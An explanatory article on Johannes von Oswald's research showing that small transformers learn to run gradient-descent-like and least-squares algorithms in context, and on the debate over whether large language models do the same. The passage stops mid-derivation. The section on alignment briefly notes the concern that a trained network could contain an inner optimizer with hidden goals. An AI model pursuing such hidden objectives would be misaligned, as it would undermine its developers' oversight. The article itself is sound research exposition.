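# Johannes von Oswald on in-context learning and mesa-optimization in transformers

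## Von Oswald's research and the ideas it builds on

Johannes von Oswald is a machine learning researcher at Google in Zurich. He mainly studies the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. With colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, he showed that small transformers trained on simple prediction problems run their own learning algorithm while they process an input. This algorithm closely resembles gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks. The result is relevant to how language models pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and to the worry in AI safety that a trained network might contain an optimizer nobody designed.

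### Career and aims

Von Oswald came to the subject from mathematics. The CV he put online in 2025 lists a bachelor's degree from the Technical University of Berlin, with a thesis on the N-body problem in mechanics, and a master's from the Technical University of Munich. He did his doctorate at ETH Zurich from 2018 to 2023 under Angelika Steger and João Sacramento. He joined Google as a research scientist in 2023 and became a senior research scientist in 2025. His group there is the Paradigms of Intelligence Team, which Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas founded, according to MIT's Poggio Lab. His Google profile still listed him at the company in November 2026.

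Von Oswald's doctoral work began outside transformer research. The earliest paper in ML Anthology's list of von Oswald's publications, from 2020, is on continual learning, the problem of teaching a network one task after another without it losing the ability to do the earlier ones. The paper used a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of a second network. Papers on meta-learning (roughly, learning how to learn) followed in 2021 and 2022, and the first transformer paper in 2023. Most of this work uses the idea that one network can set the weights of another, and an older form of that idea is discussed below.

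On his homepage, von Oswald says the current aim is to find out how language models "can move beyond pattern matching to learn and implement algorithmic-like solutions". A multiplication algorithm, for example, works on numbers that nobody has ever multiplied, whereas a pattern matcher relies on having seen a similar problem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, a talk at an alignment workshop in New Orleans, von Oswald (2023) explained the motivation for the research. Language models seem to learn from examples in the prompt, and the group wanted to know "What happens here? Why does this happen?"

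The newest papers also look for procedures inside networks. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), Kobayashi, Schimpf, von Oswald and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move of agents navigating a grid. They fitted linear probes, which are linear models that read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations. The probes could recover which subgoal an agent was heading for, although the transformer had only learned to predict one step at a time. They then trained a second network, which they class as a kind of hypernetwork, to steer the transformer's activations.

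*From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026), another of von Oswald's collaborations, compared language models that run the same block of layers repeatedly with models that grow during training by duplicating their middle layers. Both kinds shifted more of their computation to late layers and showed repeating patterns across their depth. When the researchers made a grown model repeat a middle block at test time, which it had never done in training, its accuracy as much as doubled on some elementary reasoning tasks, such as finding c given a=3, b=8, c=a. Von Oswald has also begun working with Charlotte Frenkel on hardware for neural networks.

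### Transformers and self-attention

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates the vectors, and the network uses the final vector to predict the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The layers' computations depend on the network's weights, which are numbers that change during training but stay fixed during a forward pass.

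Some layers process each token by itself. Information moves between tokens only in the self-attention layers. From every token's vector $e_i$, such a layer computes three further vectors by multiplying it with three weight matrices: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. To update token $j$, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token in view (multiply matching entries, add them up), which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. The layer then adds up the values in those proportions and adds the result to the token:

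$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_j)}{\sum_m \exp(k_m^\top q_j)}$$

where $P$ is one more weight matrix. Real models run several such "heads" side by side in each layer and sum their outputs.

Suppose two earlier tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 5 and 7, and the current token has the query (1, 0). The scores are 1 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer retrieves about 5.54, which is mostly the first value with some of the second mixed in.

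Linear self-attention leaves out the softmax and uses the scores themselves as weights. In the example, it retrieves 1 × 5 + 0 × 7 = 5. If the query doubles to (2, 0), the linear layer's answer doubles to 10, while the softmax layer's answer rises only to 5.24. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) describes this omission as its only departure from the standard layer. However, standard transformers use softmax, so a proof about linear self-attention does not carry over to them without further evidence. Linear self-attention is also used in practice: several recent language-model architectures, including Mamba2 and DeltaNet, use variants of it to save memory.

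### In-context learning, and a problem simple enough to study it

In-context learning happens when a model gets better at a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, gave an example in a 2024 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think*. He described an evaluation that used a human language so obscure that the model could not translate it at all. Douglas said that with material on the language in its context, the model learned it better than a human expert could in a couple of months.

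That example makes it hard to argue that the model merely recalled something from training. But it reveals little about the mechanism, because nobody can write down what an ideal learner of an unfamiliar language would compute at each step, which leaves nothing to compare the model with. Von Oswald and colleagues therefore chose problems where the right answer has a formula, the basic one being linear regression.

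In linear regression the learner gets pairs of inputs and targets $(x_i, y_i)$ and looks for a matrix $W$ such that $Wx_i$ comes close to $y_i$. The usual measure of failure is the squared error, averaged over the $N$ pairs:

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$$

The $W$ that makes this as small as possible is the least-squares solution, and a formula gives it directly. Gradient descent gets there by steps. It works out in which direction the loss falls fastest and moves $W$ a little that way:

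$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Each pair contributes its current error times its input, so pairs the model already fits contribute nothing.

One can follow this by hand with single numbers in place of vectors. Suppose the pairs are 1→2 and 2→4, whose rule is "double it", and the learning rate is 0.1. At $W = 0$, the loss is 5. The first step moves $W$ to 0.5 and reduces the loss to about 2.8. The second moves $W$ to 0.875, and after ten steps $W$ is about 1.89, approaching 2. Training a language model follows the same principle, with billions of weights and a loss that measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

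A regression problem can also serve as a prompt. The prompt lists input-target pairs as tokens, followed by a last input without its target, and the transformer has to predict that target. Its weights do not change, so any fitting has to happen in the activations, within one forward pass.

### Slow weights and fast weights

Researchers have long built systems that learn at two speeds. Slow changes to a network's parameters over many tasks prepare it to adapt quickly to a new one. Von Oswald and colleagues trace this approach, called meta-learning, to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber and others from 1987 onwards. In the von Oswald team's regression experiments, every training example is a new task with its own randomly drawn $W$, so memorizing any particular $W$ does not help the transformer. It can lower the loss only by learning a procedure for getting from the pairs to a prediction.

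In much of the earlier work on meta-learning, researchers supplied the learning procedure. MAML, a well-known method from 2017, searches for initial weights from which a network can adapt quickly to a new task by gradient descent. A transformer's designers don't build gradient descent into its forward pass, so if researchers find it there, training must have produced it.

Von Oswald's research also builds on the "fast weights" that Schmidhuber proposed in the early 1990s. In his design, a slow network learns by gradient descent to set the weights of a second network. These fast weights change with every new input, and the primer *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* describes them as a short-term memory. To store a value $v$ under a key $k$, the slow network adds the outer product $vk^\top$, a matrix, to the fast weights. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proved in *Linear Transformers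 Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) that linear self-attention is formally equivalent to this method.

The reason is a regrouping of terms:

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i^\top q) = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\,q = \Phi q$$

On the left, the layer compares the query with every key and adds up the values. On the right, it multiplies the query by a single matrix $\Phi$, which gains one term per token. In the earlier example, $\Phi$ is 5 × (1, 0) + 7 × (0, 1) = (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) returns 5, as before. The regrouping fails with softmax because every score passes through an exponential before the sum. The trained weights stay fixed in a forward pass, but a linear layer also builds $\Phi$ from the context alone, uses it exactly like a weight matrix, and discards it when the sequence ends.

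Plain addition makes a poor memory when keys overlap. Store 5 under the key (1, 0) and then 7 under (0.6, 0.8), and a query with the first key returns 9.2, while one with the second returns 10. An alternative, the delta rule, first checks what the memory already returns for the new key and writes only the difference:

$$\Phi \leftarrow \Phi + \beta\,(v - \Phi k)\,k^\top$$

With $\beta = 1$, the second key now returns exactly 7, and the first returns 7.4, which is still wrong but closer than before. This formula has the same form as the regression step above, with keys as inputs and values as targets. It is one step of gradient descent on the squared error of the latest pair. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, point out that plain addition is also a gradient step, but on a different loss, which is lower when $\Phi k$ points the same way as $v$.

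By 2021, engineers knew how to build a layer that does a little gradient descent on its context. DeltaNet, which Schlag and colleagues proposed that year, has the delta rule built in. Von Oswald's group set out to test whether an ordinary transformer would learn to do something similar through training alone, which nobody had established.

### A word from alignment

Mesa-optimization occurs when one optimization process, such as the training of a neural network, produces a second one that runs inside the trained network. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. They were concerned that the inner optimizer might pursue a different objective. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) borrow the term to indicate that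 the model acquires the process through training rather than having it built into its architecture. The inner objective in their papers is a squared prediction error on the context, unlike the hidden goals that made the term famous.

The work reached a wider audience through Patel's podcast, where Douglas and Trenton Bricken discussed it in 2024. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, brought it up in the October 2025 episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* to counter Patel's suggestion that in-context learning is not gradient descent.

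Other explanations of in-context learning were available when the first paper appeared. A transformer might use its context as an associative memory and look up the stored item nearest to the query. It might also rely on induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had argued earlier in 2022 that these circuits contribute heavily to in-context learning. On many prompts, either mechanism could look like learning without fitting a model to the examples, so it was unclear what algorithm a model runs when it learns from its context.

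## In-context learning as gradient descent

In a paper at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), von Oswald and colleagues proposed an explanation of in-context learning in transformers trained on auto-regressive tasks, where a model predicts each token from the ones before it. Their Hypothesis 1 is that these transformers construct an "implicit auto-regressive inner loss" from the data in their context during the forward pass, and learn in context by using gradients to reduce it.

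The team proved that an attention layer can perform gradient descent and gave strong evidence that training leads small transformers to do it. They conjectured that large language models do it too.

### Changing the data instead of the weights

Gradient descent changes weights, and a forward pass can't. Proposition 1 of the paper gets around this by moving the change into the data. After one gradient step $\Delta W$, the loss of a linear model is

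$$L(W+\Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert (W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)\rVert^2$$

The middle expression changes the weights and leaves the targets fixed. The expression on the right keeps the original weights and subtracts $\Delta W x_i$, the amount the step would have added to the prediction, from each target. Both give the same errors, so a network that can rewrite its tokens can take the step without changing its weights.

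One linear self-attention layer is enough for the rewriting. Suppose each token holds an input and its target side by side, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$. Von Oswald and colleagues chose weight matrices that make each token's key and query equal to its input, and its value equal to the current error $W_0x_i - y_i$, where $W_0$ is the starting model. The last matrix, $P$, multiplies everything by $\eta/N$. The layer then adds this to the target of token $j$:

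$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(W_0x_i - y_i)\,(x_i^\top x_j) = -\Delta W x_j$$

That is exactly the required change. The query token, whose target is unknown, starts with $-W_0x$ in its target slot and ends with $-(W_0+\Delta W)x$. Flipping the sign gives the updated model's prediction.

With the pairs 1→2 and 2→4, a starting weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.4, one step of gradient descent moves the weight to (0.4/2)(2·1 + 4·2) = 2, so the prediction for a query of 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. Attention gets the same prediction without computing the weight. It multiplies each target by the product of its input and the query, then adds the results and scales the sum, which gives (0.4/2)(2·3 + 4·6) = 6.

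If the pairs are changed to 2→4 and 4→8, the rule is still "double it", but the same learning rate takes the weight to 8 and the prediction to 24 instead of 6. Doubling the inputs and targets makes the step four times as large. A learner that could adjust its rate could correct for this, but the rate is part of the layer's fixed weights, so the layer only works well on inputs of roughly the size it was made for.

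Ekin Akyürek and colleagues investigated the same hypothesis in parallel. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, they showed that transformers can perform simple operations such as moving and multiplying data, and combined these into gradient descent. Their construction needs several layers for one step of gradient descent, whereas von Oswald's needs only one and is simple enough to compare weight by weight with a trained model.

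### What training finds in small models

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear self-attention layer on regression tasks. Each task had ten pairs of inputs and noise-free targets, and each input was a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1. The researchers then used 10,000 new tasks to compare the trained layer with one step of gradient descent at the best learning rate they could find.

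The trained layer and the hand-built one had the same loss and made nearly the same predictions. Their sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes with each entry of the test input, also agreed almost perfectly. This is a strong check for a linear predictor, because the sensitivities are the coefficients of the fitted model. Different algorithms can produce the same model, so the researchers also compared the weights. After correcting for an arbitrary scale factor, they averaged the trained weights with the hand-built ones and got a layer that performed just as well.

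The trained layer also matched gradient descent outside the training range. On larger inputs, both the layer and gradient descent with the same fixed learning rate performed worse. The researchers also applied the layer 50 times in a row, although they had trained it for only a single use. With each update scaled down to 75%, the loss kept falling, as it did for gradient descent.

A single linear layer can express only a narrow family of functions, and one gradient step on a linear model is one of them. *Beyond the Black Box* recounts that theorists have since proved this step is the best a single such layer can do when the inputs are normally distributed. Kwangjun Ahn and colleagues extended the analysis in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), the optimal layer performs one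 step of preconditioned gradient descent, meaning it also rescales the data to make the step more effective. The experiment therefore shows that training reaches the optimum, but the architecture and the task largely determined what that optimum would be.

The fit loosens as the model gets closer to a standard transformer. A single softmax head could not match gradient descent in the team's tests. Two heads came much closer, and von Oswald and colleagues offer an explanation. For small scores, the exponential in softmax is roughly one plus the score, so each head produces the linear answer plus an unwanted constant, and a second head can subtract the constant. The trained weights showed this kind of cancellation. Still, the loss stayed above that of gradient descent and the alignment fell short of 1, so strictly speaking the softmax model was running some other algorithm. (The group later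 found softmax layers that act almost linearly.)

Two further experiments added parts of a real transformer. One added the MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Proposition 2 of the paper states that if an MLP first turns each input $x$ into features $m(x)$, the attention layer can do gradient descent on a linear model of those features, and such a model can fit curves. The experiment used sine waves of varying height and phase, with ten points from each. The trained transformer's curves closely resembled those of an MLP whose output layer had taken one gradient step, though the sensitivities again did not match perfectly.

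In text, a question and its answer don't arrive in the same token, so for the other experiment von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and targets in alternating tokens and trained a model with two attention layers. It took about ten times as long to train and reached the loss of one gradient step rather than two. Shortly before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output became sensitive only to the neighbouring token. The researchers conclude that the first layer copies each target next to its input, a process known as token binding, and the second takes the gradient step. They could not get this to work with linear attention in the first layer, so softmax, although it spoils the gradient step, seems to make the copying learnable.

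### Deeper models and the case for Newton's method

Stacking $K$ copies of the constructed layer gives $K$ steps of gradient descent. The multi-layer transformers that von Oswald and colleagues trained generally did better than that. The team found a variant of gradient descent that fits them, and named it GD++. Besides adjusting the targets, each layer transforms the inputs:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$$

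Here the columns of $X$ are the inputs in the context, and $\gamma$ is a single adjustable number. Plain gradient descent is slow when the inputs spread much further in some directions than in others, because a step small enough for the widest direction is too small for the rest. GD++ makes the spread, as measured by the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, more even. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, then $\gamma = 0.1$ changes them to 1.44 and 0.81, and their ratio drops from 4 to about 1.8.

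GD++ almost perfectly matched a model that runs one layer twice. It also matched a five-layer model, but only after the researchers had tuned a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in total. The correction is visible in the looped model's trained weights, which is evidence against the suspicion that the researchers adjusted the algorithm until it fit. Single-layer models don't show the correction because the transformed inputs only matter to a later layer. The evidence for the five-layer model is weaker, since averaging its trained weights with the constructed ones raised the loss.

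Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that the learned algorithm resembles iterative Newton's method more than gradient descent. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style softmax transformer on regression with 20-dimensional inputs, then fitted a new readout to each layer and compared its predictions with successive steps of known methods. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer made about as much progress as three steps of iterative Newton's method. Gradient descent needed hundreds of steps to match the progress made by some single layers.

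Newton's method is called second-order because it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. In regression, the hard part of the least-squares formula is inverting the matrix $S = X^\top X$ (here the rows of $X$ are the inputs), and the iterative version improves a guess $M$ at the inverse:

$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$$

If $S$ is the number 10, its inverse is 0.1. Newton's method takes a first guess of 0.05 to 0.075, then 0.09375, then 0.0996. Each step squares the relative error, which gradient descent cannot do. On data whose spread differed by a factor of 100 between directions, gradient descent needed 2,000 steps, whereas the transformer's 12 layers matched 21 Newton iterations.

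That is strong evidence against plain gradient descent in such models, but weaker evidence against GD++. Fu and colleagues note that Max Vladymyrov and colleagues, in a 2024 paper that von Oswald co-wrote, found a variant of gradient descent that approximates the inverse implicitly and reaches second-order speed. Fu and colleagues also insist only on some second-order method, not on Newton's method in particular. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because both describe layers that, unlike plain gradient descent, correct for the shape of the data while they fit it.

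*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) gave later evidence against a neat match with any textbook method. The team altered examples in a prompt to force a particular wrong answer. This is easy to do against one gradient step. In the example above, changing the target 4 to 24 moves the prediction from 6 to 30. A transformer running the same algorithm should be vulnerable to the same attack. GPT-2-style models trained on regression did make errors, but mostly not the intended ones, and attacks designed against least squares did not transfer well either. Attacks even transferred poorly between larger models that differed only in their random starting weights, so these models may have learned different algorithms. Because the method only compares behaviour on unusual inputs, it cannot identify what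 the models run instead.

### Do language models do it?

Von Oswald and colleagues did not test a language model, and they expected their results "to only explain a limited part of a complex process". In an online reply to readers of the first version, von Oswald agreed that the claim to understand the mechanism held only for transformers with nothing but self-attention, on the simple problems studied. Von Oswald added that there was an ongoing search for a way to check the hypothesis in models pretrained on general text.

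The result may not carry over to language models. The small transformers were trained only on regression prompts, while a language model trains on text and picks up in-context learning along the way. The regression setting also "deliberately removes language semantics", according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning. A regression prompt contains everything needed to find the rule, but a language model given "hot, cold; tall, short; big," relies on already knowing that "small" is the opposite of "big". The examples only show that opposites are wanted, and recognizing a familiar task may require no fitting.

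Damai Dai and colleagues made an early argument that in-context learning in language models amounts to implicit fine-tuning, or further training of the model's own weights. They gave GPT-type models examples in a prompt, fine-tuned the same models on the same examples, and found that the internal activations shifted in similar ways. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023), Deutch, Magar and colleagues repeated the comparison with an untrained model, which could not learn in context, and found that it scored about as well. On one set of film reviews, the trained model had a similarity score of 0.05 and the untrained model 0.09, where 1 is a perfect match. They also showed that the original way of normalizing the activations could give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

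Deutch and colleagues also identify a deeper problem: in fine-tuning, the change to an early layer depends on gradients from later layers, but in a forward pass the early layer finishes before the later ones begin. This counts against Dai's version of the idea but not von Oswald's, because a transformer that fits a small temporary model in its activations doesn't need gradients with respect to its own weights. Using "gradient descent" for both ideas has confused much of the debate.

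In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) tried to test both versions on Meta's language model LLaMA-7B. In-context learning and fine-tuning produced clearly different probabilities for the next word. The model also learned much more slowly through fine-tuning, reaching 42% accuracy on a news classification task with eight examples and 69% with 512. The order of examples in a prompt also affects a language model's answers, but order makes no difference to gradient descent on a whole batch.

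The order argument is weaker than it seems because, as Deutch and colleagues reply, gradient descent does depend on order when it takes the examples one at a time. Shen and colleagues did try such variants and found that LLaMA was still more sensitive to order, but they had to guess where in the network an inner model might be, and fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer. Shen and colleagues also object that the hand-built weights consist mostly of zeros, unlike LLaMA's, but von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices need to match. The LLaMA experiments make it unlikely that in-context learning works like ordinary fine-tuning. They are much weaker evidence about whether it fits a small model in the activations, which nobody knew how to locate.

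Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models. A function vector is a compact internal representation of a task, such as "give the opposite". Researchers can extract it and add it to the model's activations on a prompt without examples, and the model then behaves much as it would with examples. Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads of each type and measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples. Disabling function vector heads reduced accuracy substantially. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads had about as little effect as disabling random heads, as long as the researchers didn't disable those that were also function vector heads.

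This fits the idea that a model uses examples mainly to identify which task to do. It doesn't rule out optimization, since the experiment doesn't show how the heads compute the vector. The models were also small and old by 2026 standards, with at most seven billion parameters.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, revived the link to weight changes with an exact result. Let $a$ be the attention output for a query without the context, and $\delta$ what the context adds to it. The next layer multiplies this output by its weights $W$. Deleting the context and changing the weights by

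$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

leaves the result the same, because $\Delta W\,a = W\delta$. As tokens arrive one by one, the equivalent weights move step by step, and one can write each step as gradient descent on some loss.

As Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, any sequence of additive weight changes can be written as gradient descent if one chooses the loss to suit. Their formula also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They recover a real least-squares loss only for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where they get the same single step as von Oswald's Proposition 1. The result correctly describes what a context does to a transformer and may be useful, but it is not evidence that language models minimize a meaningful loss.

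The best support for the hypothesis in language models comes from their behaviour. If a learner corrects its own errors, a surprising example should change it more than an expected one. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) reports that a 2025 study found this pattern in language models, much as in people. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studied prompts that contain earlier answers and their scores. Several language models shifted towards the high-scoring answers and gave them more attention. This roughly matches the effect of a policy gradient, a training method that makes rewarded outputs more likely, though the mathematical correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions. Both findings suggest that language models use errors and scores in their context, but other learning rules would produce the same behaviour.

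## Mesa-optimization in next-token prediction

The transformers in the first paper were trained on regression tasks, whereas language models are trained only to predict the next token. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on next-element prediction alone and looked for a learning algorithm inside them. The paper has a 2023 version and a heavily revised 2024 version, whose experiments overlap but whose claims differ.

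### Sequences that a model cannot memorize

The training sequences come from linear dynamical systems. Each element $s_t$ is a list of numbers, and the same matrix turns every element into the next one, apart from some random noise $\epsilon_t$:

$$s_{t+1} = W^* s_t + \epsilon_t$$

As in the regression experiments, the researchers drew a new $W^*$ for each sequence, so memorizing one does not help. Storing the average matrix would not help either, because random orthogonal matrices average to zero. The model can predict well only by inferring $W^*$ from the earlier part of the sequence.

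An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, so the sequences don't shrink towards zero. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the models learned different algorithms in systems whose states converge.

The 2024 revision adds two harder kinds of data. In partly observed systems, the model receives only part of the underlying state, so it has to combine several earlier observations to predict the next one. In nonlinear systems, no matrix maps one element to the next, so the model first needs features on which a linear fit works. MLP layers can provide such features, as the first paper showed.

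### The proposed algorithm

A sequence contains its own training data, since each element is an input whose target is the element after it. From 1, 2, 4, a learner can extract the pairs 1→2 and 2→4 and then predict what follows 4. Von Oswald and colleagues propose that the transformer does this by fitting a temporary linear model $W$ to the pairs, with the loss

$$L_t(W) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{t'+1} - Ws_{t'}\rVert^2$$

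This mesa-objective is the same squared error that the base optimizer minimizes, but for a small model inside the network and a single sequence.

The first step is token binding, in which an early layer copies each element into the token of its successor.

The later layers could then take one gradient step each. However, a model that predicts the next token may only look backwards, and under that restriction a stack of one-step layers amounts to an odd online method that should do worse than ordinary gradient descent. The researchers therefore propose that most layers prepare the data and the last one takes a single, very effective step. The target of this procedure is the least-squares prediction:

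$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \Big(\sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}s_{t'}^\top\Big)A^{-1}s_t, \qquad A = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'}s_{t'}^\top + \frac{1}{\lambda}I$$

The term with $\lambda$ is a regularizer, which stops the fitted weights from becoming extreme when there is little data. Multiplying by the sum in brackets is a job for one linear attention layer. The difficult part is $A^{-1}s_t$, the preconditioned input, and here the construction uses a truncated Neumann series, which approximates an inverse by repeated multiplication. Starting from $x = 0$, each layer applies the correction

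$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,(s_t - Ax)$$

To compute $Ax$, a layer has to take the dot product of $x$ with every earlier element and add up the elements, each weighted by its dot product. Linear attention can also do this. If $A$ is the number 4, $s_t$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 0.2, then $x$ goes from 0.2 to 0.24 to 0.248, approaching 1/4.

For the sequence 1, 2, 4 without a regularizer, $A$ is 1² + 2² = 5, and preconditioning turns the current input 4 into 4/5 = 0.8. The last layer multiplies this by 2·1 + 4·2 = 10 and predicts 8, which continues the doubling exactly. Plain gradient descent would need many steps or a step size suited to these numbers.

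### What the trained models contain

Von Oswald and colleagues began with a single layer of linear attention and supplied the token binding themselves by placing each element and its predecessor in one token. The trained weights showed the pattern of the one-step construction, plus some noise. The match became perfect once the researchers also fitted the starting weights $W_0$ of the inner model, so training had apparently produced a useful starting point as well as a step size. This is direct evidence, since one can read the algorithm off the weight matrices. The algorithm is a poor one for the task, however, and its error doesn't even fall steadily as the context grows.

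With six linear layers, the weights are still regular but harder to understand. The researchers found a formula with 16 parameters per attention head that could replace the 3,200 trained ones, and averaging the two sets of weights barely reduced accuracy. But the formula is convoluted, and they concede that it is difficult to interpret as an optimizer.

Von Oswald and his colleagues used one linear probe to predict the next element $s_{t+1}$ from each layer's activations, and another to predict the preconditioned input $A^{-1}s_t$. Both became more accurate with depth and with longer contexts, which suggests that the model preconditions the data and reduces the prediction error at the same time. The second probe is more informative, because the first would improve with depth in almost any network that builds up its answer gradually, whereas there is little reason for $A^{-1}s_t$ to appear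 unless the model is solving something like a least-squares problem. Still, a probe only shows that a quantity is available in the activations, and the model might not use it.

The last models were ordinary softmax transformers, which received one element per token and had to learn token binding. They learned it, and after the first layer each token depended mostly on itself and the one before. In a seven-layer model, the preconditioned input became easier to decode through the early layers, while the prediction improved abruptly at the last layer. This order matches the proposed algorithm, and models with MLPs and layer normalization behaved similarly. But the weights were too ambiguous to interpret, because the model learns its own way of encoding the inputs.

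The 2024 revision adds two more pieces of indirect evidence. The softmax layers after the first act almost linearly when the inputs have many dimensions, probably because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their scores stay in the small range where softmax is close to linear. This narrows the gap between the linear theory and standard transformers, at least on this kind of data. The errors of three-layer and seven-layer softmax models also fall with context length much as the theory predicts. This is the weakest of these findings, because any good method of solving the problem would produce similar error curves.

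### A different second step from induction heads

Token binding is also the first half of an induction head. In both cases, an early layer attaches each token to its predecessor, but the two accounts differ in what happens next. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, there is no earlier 4, so an induction head has nothing to copy and cannot produce an 8 by copying from this context. A model fitted to the earlier pairs can still handle the 4, even though it has never seen that input.

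Von Oswald and colleagues also found copying in the first layers of small language models, as Olsson's group had. They say their theory predicts this, because the copying sets up the internal training set. But the induction-head account predicts it equally well. Only evidence from the later layers could distinguish the two accounts, and nobody interpreted those layers in the language models.

### A test with the wrong kind of prompt

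After training the seven-layer softmax model, the researchers tested it on a new task. They wrote the regression prompts from the first paper as one sequence, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$, with $y_i = W^*x_i$. The model's error fell as the number of examples grew, so a transformer trained only to predict the next element could learn from labelled examples.

The theory also predicts a mistake. A model that binds neighbouring tokens will learn from the pair $x_1 \to y_1$, but also from $y_1 \to x_2$, although $x_2$ is unrelated to $y_1$. Nearly half of its internal training set is therefore spurious. Von Oswald and colleagues calculated the least-squares solution for this contaminated set and compared it with the transformer. Both showed an early rise in error followed by a similar decline. The rise is expected because, with only a few examples, the fit adapts to the spurious pairs, which distorts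 its predictions for new inputs.

More examples don't remove the problem entirely. The real pairs pull the fit towards $W^*$ and the unrelated ones towards zero, so with equal numbers of each, least squares ends up near $W^*/2$ and its predictions are about half the correct values. The researchers reduced the error considerably by tuning a single extra token and placing it after every pair as a separator. A tuned token at the start of the prompt further improved the first few predictions. The model could also learn a second task after the first in the same prompt, overwriting its fit to the first.

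This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because there are few reasons why a model would make the same specific error as least squares when that error depends on how the model pairs up its tokens. Sharing a strength with least squares is unremarkable, since many good methods would.

### When training finds the algorithm

In the group's experiments, training found these solutions. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked when training is guaranteed to find them. They analysed a single linear attention layer trained on noiseless sequences $x_{t+1} = Wx_t$, where $W$ is diagonal and leaves the size of every coordinate unchanged. They proved that the layer converges to one that implements exactly one step of gradient descent on the least-squares loss if the first element of each sequence comes from a suitable distribution,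 such as one with independent, mean-zero coordinates.

The resulting learner can predict poorly because its step size is fixed. If the first elements of the sequences are normally distributed, the model's prediction is on average only a fifth of the true value, even with very long training sequences. One gradient step multiplies the correct answer for each coordinate by the step size times that coordinate's squared magnitude. No single step size works for coordinates of different sizes, and because large ones dominate the squared error, training settles on a small step. The model succeeds when each sequence starts from a vector with a single nonzero entry of a fixed size, because one step size then works in every case.

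When Zheng and colleagues fixed the first element to a vector of ones, they proved that training does not lead to plain gradient descent. In simulations, the layer learned something closer to a preconditioned step. So which algorithm emerges depends on details of the data, even in a very simple model. The proofs also assume a convenient starting point for the weights, though simulations from random starting weights gave the same test results. Because the proofs assume tokens that already contain neighbouring elements, they don't explain how a transformer learns token binding.

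### A layer with the solver built in

If transformers spend several layers approximating a least-squares solution, one could build a layer that computes it outright. Von Oswald and colleagues did this with the mesa-layer. It treats keys as inputs and values as targets, and at every token it finds the fast weights $\Phi$ that best fit all the pairs so far:

$$\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert v_i - \Phi k_i\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$$

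Setting the gradient to zero gives the solution

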